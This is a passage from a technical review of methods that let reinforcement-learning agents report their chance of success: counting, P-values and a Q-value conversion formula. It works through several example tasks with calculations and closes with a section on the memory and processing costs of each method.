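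Real episodes don't stop at random, so the true chance of success is at least Q/R, provided that the Q-value is accurate and all other rewards are penalties. A robot with a Q-value of 0.621 could therefore tell a user that it has at least a 62% chance of success. That is a safer claim than 89.7%, but over long distances the bound becomes too low to be useful. In the 50-step corridor with γ at 0.9, the robot could say only that its chance is at least 0.5%.

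Naderian and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing the discount with a deadline. Their agent learns the probability of reaching a goal within h steps if it takes a given action and then acts as well as possible. They note that Q-values rarely correspond to probabilities, whereas this estimate is one by definition. In their example, the goal is five steps away, γ is 0.99, and a wrong first move adds two steps. The Q-values of the right and wrong moves are 0.951 and 0.932, which the formula would convert to 98.9% and 98.5%. With a deadline of five steps, the probabilities are 100% and 0%. A user who asked "why not that way?" would learn much more from the deadline probabilities, because they show that the other route would make the robot late. However, this is a learning-based method, because the agent has to learn these probabilities for many deadlines. The probabilities also describe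 an agent that adjusts its behaviour to the time left, which an ordinary Q-learning or SARSA agent does not do.

### Faithful to the ranking, but not calibrated

The formula preserves the order of the Q-values, except where the cut makes several results 0% or 100%. When the agent picks the action with the highest Q-value, that action also has the highest percentage, or ties for it. The explanation is *faithful* in this respect because it reflects the values that determined the choice. If the agent picked a lower-ranked action to explore, the percentages would show that too, and the robot could tell the user that it was trying something out.

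Counting and P-values offer no such guarantee. Take the earlier example of a short route and a longer, more reliable one, with γ at 0.9 and no penalty for failure:

| Route | True success rate | Q-value | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two moves | 85% | 0.765 | 94.2% |
| Five moves | 95% | 0.623 | 89.7% |

The agent takes the short route because it is quicker, although accurate P-values would rank the long route first. The formula ranks the short route first, which matches the agent's choice, but a robot that said "I went this way because it has a 94% chance of reaching the table, against 90% for the other" would be giving its user false information.

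Naderian and colleagues illustrate the conflict between speed and reliability with a mouse that can take a short path close to a cat or a longer, safer one. Ayoub and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies in a task with a time limit, this conflict disappears once the discount factor γ passes a threshold below 1. Above that threshold, the agent always prefers the policy with the highest chance of success and uses speed only to break ties. In the two-route example, the agent switches to the long route when γ is above about 0.964. With γ at 0.99, the formula gives 96% for the short route and 98% for the long one. This ranks the routes correctly, but the percentages still don't match the true chances, and the 10-point gap between the routes shrinks to 2.

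The formula's result is best read as a score that combines distance and risk. It could support a statement such as "I rated left highest and right nearly as high." Developers would have to check its calibration, as they would for P-values, before calling it a chance of success. They could then fit a correction for a given task, but a single correction would still fail wherever a safe, distant goal and a risky, nearby one have the same Q-value.

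### The slip factor

The formula then multiplies the result by 1 − σ. In the version of the six rooms with slips, σ is 0.1, so every percentage falls by a tenth. In one published example, a robot in room 1 has a Q-value of 0.8166 for moving towards the table. The formula gives 95.6% before the adjustment and 86.0% after it, close to the 85.93% that Cruz and colleagues report.

In the same experiment, the door out of the level from room 1 has a Q-value of 0.1202. The formula converts this to 48.6%, but the published figure is 22.67%. Averaging may explain the gap. The results cover 20 agents, and any agent with a Q-value near or below zero contributes 0% to the average percentage, however high the other agents' Q-values are.

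The formula applies the slip factor once, whatever the length of the route. If each move had a 10% chance of slipping and any slip ended the attempt, the chance of success would be 73% over three moves and 35% over ten, so a single factor of 0.9 would be much too high. But a slip in room 0 does no lasting harm, because the robot either enters the other path to the table or stays where it is and tries again. The factor lowers the percentage there too, and it caps every action at 90%, even one that is certain to succeed.

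A more basic objection is that the Q-values already include the effect of slips. The agent learns them from what happens after each action, so slips that make it fail or arrive late lower its Q-values. Multiplying by 1 − σ therefore counts the slips twice.

We can calculate this error in the six rooms for a trained robot that always tries to take the best door. Assume that when it slips in one of the middle rooms, it leaves by the exit half the time and stays put the other half. It then gets through each middle room with a probability of 0.90/0.95, or 94.7%, and through both to the table with a probability of 89.8%. Its learned Q-value for the first move is 0.629. Without the slip factor, the formula gives 89.9%, which is almost exactly right for the reasons that apply to the six rooms in general. With the factor, it gives 80.9%, about nine points too low.

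The experiments might not reveal this double counting. Cruz and colleagues use counted success rates as their baseline, and those are also too low for a trained robot because they include its early failures. A factor that lowers the introspection-based estimates could therefore bring them closer to the baseline while making them less accurate.

In the simulation, the designers chose the factor σ themselves. A robot in a house would have to estimate it by recording how often its moves ended in the wrong place, so it would need a memory again. Its designers would also have to define the intended result of each action, which is harder with camera images than with six numbered rooms. Cruz and colleagues point out that real slip rates may vary from state to state, and they leave the effect of different values to later work.

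Using a separate slip rate for each action could make the explanation contradict the agent's choice. A single factor reduces all the percentages by the same proportion, so their order stays the same. Suppose the robot prefers a slippery door with a Q-value of 0.80 to a dry one with a Q-value of 0.75, and these values already reflect how often it slips at each door. With slip rates of 10% and 0%, the formula would give 85.6% for the slippery door and 93.8% for the dry one. The robot's preferred door would then appear less likely to lead to success, and the method would lose its main advantage over counting and P-values.

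Later versions of the formula often omit the factor. *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Introspection in a Non-episodic Task* (Ayala, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) left it out when adapting the method to a game without a final goal, and the 2022 study of public opinion also omitted it. *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios* kept it. Omitting the factor is the better choice for an agent with accurate Q-values.

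## Introspection with negative rewards, images and tasks that never end

The formula that converts a Q-value into a success probability, ½ log₁₀(Q/R) + 1, assumes an agent that receives a single positive reward when it finishes its task. Researchers have since applied it to a robot arm that earns rewards along the way, a video game with no final goal, and a drone whose Q-values can be negative. They obtained a percentage each time, but that percentage often depends more on how they chose R or rescaled the Q-values than on the agent's chance of success.

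### The sorting arm

Cruz and colleagues trained ten simulated arms to sort six objects, for 300 episodes each. The arm can grab, drop, move right or move left. It earns a reward for each object it sorts and loses 1 if it puts an object on the wrong table, which ends the episode. During training, the average Q-value for grabbing at the start of the task ranged from 0.25 to 0.45. With R set to 3, the total reward for a perfect run, a Q-value of 0.45 converts to a probability of 59%. The arm could then explain that it grabbed an object because this gave it a 59% chance of sorting them all, compared with 38% for moving left.

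Cruz and colleagues didn't compare these figures with how often the arms completed the task. They thought counting wasn't feasible with camera images. But the 59% applies only to the start of the task, so they could have tested it by running the trained arms and counting how many attempts ended with all six objects in place.

The Q-value can't replace that count, because an arm collects reward even when it fails. The following Q-values are calculated for arms that take three steps to sort each object:

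| What the arm always does | Completion rate | Q-value at the start | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts all six objects without delay | 100% | 1.12 | 79% |
| Wastes eight steps, then sorts all six | 100% | 0.47 | 60% |
| Sorts five and misplaces the sixth | 0% | 0.78 | 71% |
| Sorts three and misplaces the fourth | 0% | 0.42 | 57% |

A figure of about 59% could therefore come from an arm that always completes the task or from one that never does. The percentage can also fall while the arm is doing well. For a perfect arm, it starts at 79% but is only 72% when one object is left, because the arm has already collected 2 of the 3 points and the formula still divides by 3.

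The 38% for moving left is doubtful too. An empty arm that moves left can't misplace an object. If it then moves back and continues as usual, it loses about two steps, which would lower the formula's result by less than 5 points instead of 21. The design of the network may account for the larger gap. According to the paper, the network's last layer is a softmax, which makes the four outputs positive numbers that add up to 1. Before training, such a network would give each action about 0.25, which is also the lowest value reported for grabbing. If the description is accurate, the outputs are relative scores for the actions and couldn't represent the true Q-value of a perfect start, 1.12, or of a certain mistake, −1.

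Cruz and colleagues conclude that introspection scales up easily to continuous tasks. The calculation does scale easily, but this experiment doesn't show that the result is accurate.

### Space Invaders

In Space Invaders, the player shoots at alien ships and has three lives. The game ends when the lives run out, but it has no final goal, only a score that keeps rising. Ayala and colleagues therefore replaced R with the largest reward available in any single step. They trained nine agents for 50 million steps each with Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to DQN. In the opening position, the average Q-values of the six actions lay between 6.85 and 7.15, and the formula converted them to between 67.8% and 68.8%.

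Ayala and colleagues acknowledge that such similar figures would be hard to use in a "why not?" answer. They suspect that the agent can begin a successful sequence with any of the six actions. If so, the agent could use the small gap to tell a user that its first move makes little difference. A moment when a bullet is about to hit the player would be a better test, but they report percentages only for the opening position.

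They don't give the number they used for R, but the published figures reveal it. For the lowest Q-value:

1. The formula gives 0.678 = ½ log₁₀(6.85/R) + 1, so log₁₀(6.85/R) = −0.644.
2. This means that 6.85/R = 0.227, so R is about 30.

The highest Q-value gives the same answer. A ship in the top row of the swarm is worth 30 points, but a bonus ship worth 200 sometimes crosses the screen above the swarm. By Ayala and colleagues' definition, R should therefore be 200, which would give success probabilities of only 27% to 28%.

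Even 200 may be wrong, because the agents probably never received rewards in game points. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), an early and influential paper on learning these games from images, set every positive reward to 1 during training. This *clipping* made it possible to use the same learning rate for every game, but the agent couldn't distinguish large rewards from small ones. Ayala and colleagues used the settings recommended in *Rainbow* (2017), which also clip rewards to between −1 and 1.

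The size of their Q-values supports this. Towers and colleagues' graphs for Space Invaders had a peak every eight or nine steps. With γ at 0.99, the Q-value would be about 11 if every shot hit a ship and each hit counted as 1. An agent that misses a third of its shots would have a Q-value of about 7. Without clipping, the lowest-scoring ships are worth 5 points, so the same agent's Q-value would be 35 or more. Rainbow's settings also limit Q-values to between −10 and 10, so its network couldn't represent 35.

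The same Q-values therefore give very different percentages, depending on R:

| R | What it represents | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largest reward after clipping | 100% for every action |
| 30 | Ship in the top row | 68% to 69% |
| 200 | Bonus ship | 27% to 28% |

Choosing the right R wouldn't solve the problem, because a Q-value in an endless task measures a stream of rewards instead of the chance of one event. With γ at 0.99, an agent that earns 1% of R on every step has a Q-value equal to R, so the formula gives it a probability of 100%. The formula gives the same probability to an agent that earns a hundred times as much.

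A success probability requires an event that either happens or doesn't. For Space Invaders, the designer could choose clearing the swarm before losing a life, or surviving the next 500 steps. All nine agents cleared the swarm by the end of training. An agent could count how often it clears the swarm or learn a P-value for doing so, but nobody can recover that probability from a Q-value that also includes the rewards for every other ship.

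### The drone and its rescaled Q-values

In *Introspection-based Explainable Reinforcement Learning in Episodic and Non-episodic Scenarios*, Schroeter, Cruz and Wermter propose a way to apply the formula to negative Q-values. Their simulated drone looks for a mailbox placed at random in a square 40 metres wide, moving one metre at a time. It receives its position and its distance from the mailbox, but not the mailbox's direction. It gets a reward of 100 for finding the mailbox and 1 for getting closer, and loses 1 for moving away and 0.1 for each step. It loses 100 for trying to leave the square or taking more than 150 steps.

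They trained five agents on this task and five on an endless version, in which a new mailbox appears whenever the drone finds one. Before applying the formula, they rescaled the Q-values for each state separately:

1. Find the lowest and highest Q-values observed for any action in that state.
2. Work out how far the current Q-value lies between them, as a fraction x from 0 to 1.
3. Multiply x by R − b, where b is a small positive constant, and add b.

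The printed equation leaves out the last addition, but the range given in the text requires it. Without it, the lowest Q-value would become 0, which the formula can't convert either.

Suppose the Q-values observed in one corner range from −100 to 60. Moving left has a Q-value of 40, so x is 140/160 = 0.875, and the formula gives a 97% chance of success. Moving right has a Q-value of −8, so x is 92/160 = 0.575, and the chance is 88%. These Q-values are invented, but the percentages match the published example, in which the drone near the bottom-right corner moved left because that had the higher chance of success.

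R no longer affects the result, because step 3 multiplies by R and the formula divides by it again, leaving ½ log₁₀(x) + 1 if b is negligible. A Q-value halfway between the extremes always converts to 85%, however hard the task is. Schroeter and colleagues attribute their high percentages to the simplicity of the task and to the fact that one wrong move doesn't end the episode. But the rescaling could produce equally high percentages in a task where the drone nearly always fails.

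Schroeter and colleagues concede that an agent that failed to learn may still report high success probabilities. For example, if a drone has learned nothing and never finds the mailbox, its Q-values in some state might always have been between −101 and −99. If its best action is now at −99, the program would report a 100% chance of success for that action and 85% for an action at −100.

The grid-world cell with Q-values of −0.181 for down, −0.411 for right and −0.998 for the other two actions allows a rough check against counted outcomes. If these include the highest and lowest values observed in that cell, rescaling gives success probabilities of 100% for down, 93% for right and 0% for the other two. The counted success rates were 73.6%, 65.6% and 0%. The order is right, but a user would be told that going down never fails, when it failed in about a quarter of the recorded cases.

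Rescaling each state separately also hides differences between states. The best action can score close to 100% both beside the mailbox and in a place where the drone has almost no chance of success, so a user can't tell from the score when the drone is likely to fail. A single bad estimate can also distort the scores. If the lowest Q-value in the corner had once been −300 instead of −100, moving right would score 95% instead of 88%, even though the drone's current abilities would be the same.

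The agent also has to store two extremes for every state, so its extra memory now grows with the task. With camera images, nearly every state is new and has no stored extremes. The program could use the lowest and highest of the current Q-values instead, but then the best action would always get exactly 100%. Storing one pair of extremes for the whole task would need almost no memory and would show that some states are worse than others. But a Q-value halfway between them would still convert to 85%, whatever the drone's true chance of success.

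In the endless version, the drone reported a 97% chance of success for moving forward from the bottom-right corner and 95% for moving left. As in Space Invaders, no event defines success, since the drone goes on to the next mailbox. The ranking still makes sense, because most mailboxes appear ahead of the drone or to its left. The drone could explain that these directions usually bring it closer to a mailbox, without giving a percentage.

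### Agents without Q-values

Many agents don't have Q-values. A *policy-gradient* agent adjusts its policy directly, raising the probability of actions that turn out well. PPO, a widely used method of this type, adds a *critic*, a second network that estimates how much reward the agent can expect from its current state. As *Modern applications of machine learning in quantum sciences* (2022) points out, the value of the current state alone isn't enough to evaluate individual actions. For example, a robot that has only the value of room 0, 0.81, can't compare the left door with the right.

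After the robot moves, it can estimate the Q-value of the action it took. If going left takes it to room 1, it can add the reward it received to the discounted value of room 1. It can't do this for the right-hand door without a simulator or a learned model to predict where that door leads. State values can therefore help answer a "why?" question, but they can't answer a "why not?" question on their own.

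Language models trained by reinforcement learning raise a similar problem, although their values can be easier to interpret. In the setting of *EVPO* (2026), a model writes an answer piece by piece and receives a reward only at the end, with γ = 1. The value of an unfinished answer is then the expected final reward. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, this value is the probability of success, so it needs no conversion.

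Whether a developer can obtain that value depends on the training method. PPO trains a critic to estimate it, but GRPO, a common alternative, has no critic. GRPO samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this saves memory and avoids the difficulty of training a value function for a language model. If three of eight answers are correct, the average of 0.375 is the measured success rate for that question. But this rate describes whole answers, not individual steps, and getting it for a new question requires sampling several answers to that question too.

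A critic isn't necessarily accurate either. In tests on a small language model, *Hista and Numca* (2026) found that PPO's critic estimated state values slightly better than GRPO's group average on problems it had trained on, but not on unseen ones.

### Asking a language model to predict its own success

A user can also ask a language model how likely it is to succeed. The model generates its estimate as text, so the estimate may not reflect what made the model choose its actions. Researchers can still check these estimates against actual results.

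Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, did this with 100 difficult programming tasks. After a model had finished its attempt, a second copy of the same model inspected the code and estimated the chance that it was correct:

| Model | Average forecast | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
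| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The forecasts also barely distinguished successful attempts from failed ones. Given one success and one failure chosen at random, the models rated the success higher only 51% to 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Forecasts made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, though the differences weren't statistically significant. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution may raise the model's confidence and lead it to give less weight to the difficulty of the task.

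Asking the models to look for bugs before forecasting made them less overconfident. GPT-5.2-Codex's expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but its forecasts dropped by about the same amount for correct and incorrect code. A standard statistical correction reduced the error to 0.01 without asking the model anything more. This correction would give users an accurate average forecast but would not help them decide which piece of code to trust.

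More recent models are still overconfident, some much more than others. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked models to forecast their success before they began tasks on a computer's command line. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2, a large model, overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41. For one task, both models forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

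Overconfidence can lead to bad decisions even when a model reasons sensibly from its estimate of its chances. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were roughly rational given their stated chances of success, but they overestimated those chances and accepted too many jobs they couldn't do. Some models became more cautious after a few failures, while others hardly changed.

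Developers can train a model to make better forecasts, much as an agent learns P-values. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) had a small language model state its confidence at every step of household tasks in a text-based simulation. The training rewarded each confidence value based on how close it was to the outcome, scored 1 for success and 0 for failure. The expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, depending on the version of the reward.

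Much of that improvement came from learning that success was rare. The model's average confidence dropped from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the share of steps that belonged to successful attempts, which was only about 6%. The model also learned something about particular tasks, since the early steps in which it was most confident led to success 56% to 66% of the time, up from 49% before training. However, Hathidara found no clear improvement in telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same household task. A "why not?" answer needs an even finer distinction, between two actions in the same situation.

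## How closely the three methods agree and what each costs

Cruz and colleagues compared counted success rates, P-values and converted Q-values in the six rooms. They trained 20 agents for 300 episodes with γ at 0.9, once without slips and once with a slip rate σ of 0.1. They used the counted rates as the baseline, because these come directly from what the agents did, and measured how far the P-values and converted Q-values were from them.

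Their main measure was the *mean squared error*, the average of the squared differences between a method's figures and the baseline. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical gap of 10 percentage points. They also needed a poor imitation of the baseline for comparison, so they made a noisy copy of the counted rates. They describe the noise as having a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and the resulting errors suggest that they multiplied each rate by a random number close to 1. These are the errors for the three possible first moves from room 0:

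| Version of the task | Method | Left | Right | Stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No slips | Learning-based | 0.0117 | 0.0110 | 0.0178 |
| No slips | Introspection-based | 0.0095 | 0.0065 | 0.0083 |
| No slips | Noisy copy | 0.0187 | 0.0245 | 0.0226 |
| Slips | Learning-based | 0.0153 | 0.0171 | 0.0161 |
| Slips | Introspection-based | 0.0058 | 0.0068 | 0.0045 |
| Slips | Noisy copy | 0.0271 | 0.0166 | 0.0218 |

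The P-values were typically 10 to 13 points from the counted rates, and the converted Q-values 7 to 10 points. The noisy copy was 13 to 16 points away, although it was slightly closer than the P-values for going right in the version with slips. Cruz and colleagues concluded that either the P-values or the converted Q-values could replace counting, and that introspection came closest to the counted rates while using the least memory.

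### What the agreement can prove

The agreement shows that all three methods follow the agents' experience. After 50 episodes without slips, the counted rates averaged 48% for going left and 70% for going right. In the version with slips, they averaged 69% for left and 51% for right. The two doors are equally good, so these gaps come from the paths the agents happened to practise first. The curves for P-values and converted Q-values show the same early preferences.

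Close agreement with the baseline is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate, because the baseline still counts a trained agent's early failures. Suppose a robot now succeeds 90% of the time but its baseline count gives 80%. A correct estimate of 90% would have a squared error of 0.01 against the baseline, while an estimate of 81%, which is nine points too low, would have an error of only 0.0001. The introspection-based method's smaller errors therefore don't show that it is more accurate than the learning-based method.

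In the version without slips, all three methods ended with estimates of around 90%, which may have been too low. An agent with settled Q-values, choosing by softmax at the published temperature, would succeed about 99.9% of the time from room 0. The agents may not have reached that level after 300 episodes, but we can't tell from the methods' agreement whether they had.

The comparison also favored the introspection-based method, because Cruz and colleagues had designed its formula to give results similar to those of the other two methods. A fairer test would fix the formula first and then apply it to a different task, with longer routes or another reward.

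The noisy copy isn't a useful standard either, because its error depends on how much noise the researchers add. Halving the standard deviation to 0.1 would cut its errors to about a quarter. The copy would then be closer to the baseline than the P-values are for all six moves in the table, and closer than the converted Q-values are for four of them. Cruz and colleagues say they chose the noise level to make the control clearly different from the original, so beating it is a weak test.

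They also report high correlations between the three methods and lower ones with the noisy copy. But correlation measures whether two sets of figures rise and fall together, not whether their values are close. If one method always gave half the probability of another, the correlation would still be perfect. Any two robots that improve steadily will also produce correlated curves, even at unrelated tasks. For example, if one robot halves its distance from a 100% success rate every 28 episodes and another does so every 56, their success rates over 300 episodes have a correlation of 0.96. The noisy copy has a lower correlation mainly because it jumps up and down between episodes.

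The choice of room 0 is a further weakness because a trained robot that always tries to take the best door has exactly the same chance of success after any of the three first moves. A program that ignored the action and always reported the robot's overall success rate would be right for all three. To test whether a method can answer "why not?", researchers need a room where the actions lead to different chances of success.

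### The exact chances in an inner room

Cruz and colleagues provide such a test in an appendix, for room 1 in the version with slips. Going right takes the robot to room 3, next to the table, while going left takes it out of the level, which ends the attempt in failure. The task is simple enough that we can calculate the true chances of success for these actions.

This calculation makes the same two assumptions as the earlier one for the slip factor: each of a move's two unintended outcomes has a 5% chance, and the robot always takes the best action after that move. The paper says only that a slip may take the robot to any state it could have reached from that room. As before, a trained robot's chance of success is 94.7% from room 3 and 89.8% if it goes right from room 1. If it instead heads for the exit in room 1, it can succeed only by slipping. It has a 5% chance of staying in room 1 and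 a 5% chance of landing in room 3, so its chance of success is 0.05 × 0.898 + 0.05 × 0.947 = 9.2%.

The agents in the experiment also explored, so they didn't always take the best action. For an agent that keeps choosing by softmax at the published temperature, with settled Q-values, the chances fall slightly to about 88% and 9%. Here are the published figures beside both calculations:

| Source of the figure | On to room 3 | Out by the exit |
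|---|---|---|
| Exact, always taking the best action | 89.8% | 9.2% |
| Exact, choosing by softmax | about 88% | about 9% |
| Memory-based | 86.91% | 4.76% |
| Learning-based | 93.75% | 14.60% |
| Introspection-based | 85.93% | 22.67% |

For the good action, all three methods are within about six percentage points of both exact figures. The assumption about slips matters more than these differences. The robot's true chance would be 81% if every slip took it out by the exit, and 100% if every slip left it where it was. So we can't tell from the experiment which method is best for the good action unless the researchers specify what a slip does.

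The bad action, taking the exit, gives a clearer result. The exit works nine times in ten and a robot that has left can't come back, so the true chance of success is at most 10%, however the slips divide and however skilled the robot is. The learning-based figure is above this limit, and the introspection-based figure is more than twice the limit because the logarithm inflates small Q-values. The introspection-based method came closest to the baseline in room 0 but is the furthest from it here. Its squared error for the exit at the end of training is 0.032, compared with 0.010 for the P-value. Although that error is from a single moment and not averaged over training, it is larger than any in the room 0 comparison, including those of the noisy copy.

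The P-values could be too high by chance. Averaging over 20 agents reduces their typical error from about 13 points to about 3, so an excess of four to six points would not be very surprising.

The counted rate for the exit is probably too low because it comes almost entirely from early attempts, when an agent that slips and avoids the exit may still fail in the next room. Once the Q-values have settled, the count hardly changes because softmax chooses the exit in room 1 only about once in 550 decisions. Cruz and colleagues consider the counted figure the most accurate because it comes from actual transitions, and here it is the closest to the exact one.

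All three methods would still rank the two actions correctly. The gap between the actions' chances of success is about 80 percentage points in the exact calculation, 82 with memory, 79 with added learning and 63 with introspection. With any of the methods, the agent could soundly answer, "I didn't take the exit because it had much less chance of success." The exact percentages matter more if the user is deciding whether a risk is acceptable, since 4.76% is about one chance in 21 and 22.67% is more than one in five.

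The Q-values printed for this example also don't match the reward the paper describes. The paper gives 0.8166 for going on to room 3 and 0.1202 for the exit. With a penalty of 1 for leaving, an agent that always takes the best action afterwards should have Q-values of about 0.70 and −0.83, and the formula couldn't convert the negative one. Without the penalty, the Q-values would be about 0.80 and 0.08, much closer to the printed ones. The agents may therefore have trained with a different reward from the one in the paper, which matters because the formula's accuracy on short routes depends on the penalty.

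Researchers could settle most of these questions by repeating the comparison with the exact chances as the baseline. The robot can act in five of the six rooms and has three actions in each, so there are only 15 probabilities to calculate. Researchers would also need to calculate these for each agent's policy at several points in training, because the true chances are lower early in training.

### What each method has to store

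Cruz and colleagues argue for the two newer methods largely because they need less memory. They describe each method's storage in *O notation*, which shows how storage grows with the size of the task and leaves out fixed multiples. They give O(s·a·l·n) for counting, O(s·a) for P-values and O(1) for introspection, where s is the number of states, a the number of actions in each state, l the average number of steps per episode and n the number of episodes. O(1) means that the storage stays the same whatever the size of the task.

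The published storage figure for counting is much too high for the published procedure, which starts a new list each episode. That procedure needs O(s·a + l) storage, which doesn't grow with the number of episodes. Even an agent that kept every episode would need only l × n list entries, because each step adds one entry however many states and actions the task has. If an average episode in the six rooms takes five steps, 300 episodes make a list of 1,500 entries, whereas the published expression would give 18 × 5 × 300 = 27,000.

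The P-table has as many entries as the Q-table, 18 in the six rooms, so adding it doubles the agent's memory. Cruz and colleagues call this increase negligible. Counting needs 36 entries plus the current episode, only about twice as much memory as P-values, and even a very small computer could easily store either.

The spaceship problem shows that counting can also work alongside a neural network. In *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario*, Muñoz, Portugal and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to steer a spaceship through a grid of 100 squares. The agent had to escape from a corner full of black holes, collect a shield and then reach a wormhole. A neural network estimated the Q-values of the four possible moves, while two tables stored the counts.

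The network has 100 inputs, 256 units in its middle layer and four outputs, giving it 26,884 adjustable numbers, or *weights*. The two tables for one sub-task hold 800 counts, which adds about 3% to the numbers stored. A second network of the same size for learning P-values would have added 100%, so counting needs less storage here. Muñoz and colleagues describe a list of all the transitions the agent made during learning, but their printed procedure starts a new list each episode. They trained the agent on the first sub-task for 10,000 episodes of up to ten steps, so a full list could reach 100,000 entries, compared with at most ten under the printed procedure.

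Counting worked because the agent's state was the number of its square. With camera images, nearly every count would be zero or one, however much memory the robot had, because images of the same situation rarely match exactly. The main difficulty is recognising that they show the same situation.

A designer can sometimes solve this by keeping counts for a short description of the situation instead of for the image. For the sorting arm, the description could give the number of objects already sorted (0 to 5), the arm's position (one of three tables), and whether it is holding nothing or an object of either class. That makes 6 × 3 × 3 = 54 situations and, with four actions, 432 counts. The simulator already has this information, but a real robot would need extra sensors or another program to supply it. The figures also would not reflect anything the description leaves out, such as a colour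 the arm often misjudges.

### Adding an output instead of a network

When an agent uses a neural network for its Q-values, Cruz and colleagues propose a second network for the P-values. How much this adds to the agent depends on the size of the first network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* (2020) describes the sorting arm's network. Three layers process the image, a fourth combines the results into 256 numbers, and an output layer turns these into one value for each of the four actions. The network has about 105,000 or 265,000 weights, depending on how the image layers treat the edges of the image, which the paper doesn't specify.

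A second network would need the same number of weights again. But the output layer has only 256 × 4 + 4 = 1,028 weights, so a designer could add a second output layer for the success estimate and have both estimates share the earlier layers. This would enlarge the network by at most 1%.

Even a full second network takes little memory compared with what such an agent already uses. At four bytes per weight, the larger estimate takes about 1 MB, and perhaps a few times that during training. Before training starts, the arm stores 1,000 past steps, each with a camera image from before and after the action. At four bytes per number, those images take about 98 MB. For an image-based task, saving memory is therefore a poor reason to prefer introspection, and avoiding the time needed to train the extra estimate is a better one.

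Evidence from other agents suggests that extra outputs add little training time. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (2016) gives an Atari agent ten separate sets of output layers on top of shared image layers, to help it explore. Training took less than 20% longer than for an ordinary agent. A single output layer for success should add much less. Towers and colleagues retrained agents to predict when rewards would arrive, and each run took about seven hours on one graphics processor. That is a long time for a developer who only wants to explain an existing agent, though this method also retrains the part that chooses actions.

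If the explanation output shares layers with the Q-values, training it also changes those layers and could affect the agent's behaviour. In the 2016 experiments, for example, the ten sets of outputs together made the shared layers learn faster, and in some games the agent settled too early on a poor policy. Scaling down the outputs' combined effect on those layers improved the final scores but slowed early learning.

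A designer can avoid this by letting the success output train only its own 1,028 weights. The agent then behaves as it would have without the output. But the output must rely on features the network learned for predicting reward, which may not include everything that affects success. A separate network doesn't depend on those features, so its extra weights provide some independence as well as accuracy.

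Explanations that trace behaviour to past experience take much more computation. *RL-IF* (2026) measures the time added by tracking how training data influence an agent while it is still learning. In six simulated tasks, tracing alone made each round of training 36% to 83% longer. Tracing and then retraining the agent on selected data made each round 62% to 128% longer. Counting successes, in contrast, adds one to a table entry after each action and goes through a short list after each success.

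### Costs beyond storage

The three methods also differ in what the designer has to know and in the tasks they suit:

| | Memory-based | Learning-based | Introspection-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage according to Cruz and colleagues | O(s·a·l·n) | O(s·a) | O(1) |
| Extra storage in the six rooms | 36 counts and the current episode | 18 P-values | R and σ |
| Extra storage for the sorting arm | Not usable with raw images; 432 counts with a short description | 1,028 weights for an output layer, or 105,000 to 265,000 for a network | R and σ |
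| Extra training | None, but new episodes for an up-to-date figure | One more correction per step | None |
| What the designer must supply | A definition of success and a way to recognise repeated states | A definition of success and a suitable learning rate | R, σ if used, and a reward that closely reflects success |
| Suitable tasks | Few distinct states; episodes that succeed or fail | Tables or networks; episodes that succeed or fail | Short tasks with one main reward, for agents that have Q-values |

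Introspection needs the least computing but the most prior knowledge, because it depends on a suitable reward and the right R. Without them, someone has to change the formula for each new task, and that work doesn't appear in a comparison of memory use.

Counting and P-values need no such adjustment, but they do have to start early. If a developer decides to explain an agent that has already finished training, there are no counts or P-values to consult, so the developer would have to run new episodes. These can take less time than the original training, because the agent's policy is fixed and the program only has to estimate how well it performs. An introspection-based answer is available immediately for any agent with Q-values, even one that somebody else trained.

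### Measured use of memory and processing

*Analysis of Explainable Goal-Driven Reinforcement Learning in a Continuous Simulated Environment* directly measures the memory and processor use of the learning-based and introspection-based methods in a car-racing task. Portugal and colleagues trained an agent three times with each method, for 200 episodes each time, and recorded its resource use every 40 episodes. They report average memory use of 51.66 GB for the learning-based method and 48.48 GB for introspection.

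These totals can be misleading because Portugal and colleagues added up the readings from the five periods of each run, and the computer had only 16 GB of memory. Dividing by five gives about 10.3 GB with the second network and 9.7 GB without it, an increase of roughly 0.6 GB, or 7%. They attribute the high memory use in both cases to the images that the agent processes and stores. Each state consists of three images of 96 × 96 pixels, or 27,648 numbers. At four bytes per number, storing 10,000 past steps with a state before and after each action would take about 2.2 GB.

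They also report that memory was 98% full with the learning-based method and 93% full with introspection. A computer this close to its limit may move data to disk, and the readings may then understate how much memory a program needs, so the 7% difference is only a rough guide.

Portugal and colleagues found that the two methods used a similar percentage of the processor, even though one of them trains two networks instead of one. They didn't record how long training took, and a program that uses 50% of a processor for two hours does twice as much work as one that uses 50% for one hour. We therefore can't tell from their measurements how much longer training took because of the second network.

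The two methods also gave different chances of finishing the track, 75% with the second network and 62% with introspection. The 75% comes from a network that learned from rewards instead of successes. The 62% has a separate problem. Portugal and colleagues found that limiting the formula's results to 100% cut off part of them, so they rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1:

rescaled result = (result − lowest result) / (highest result − lowest result)

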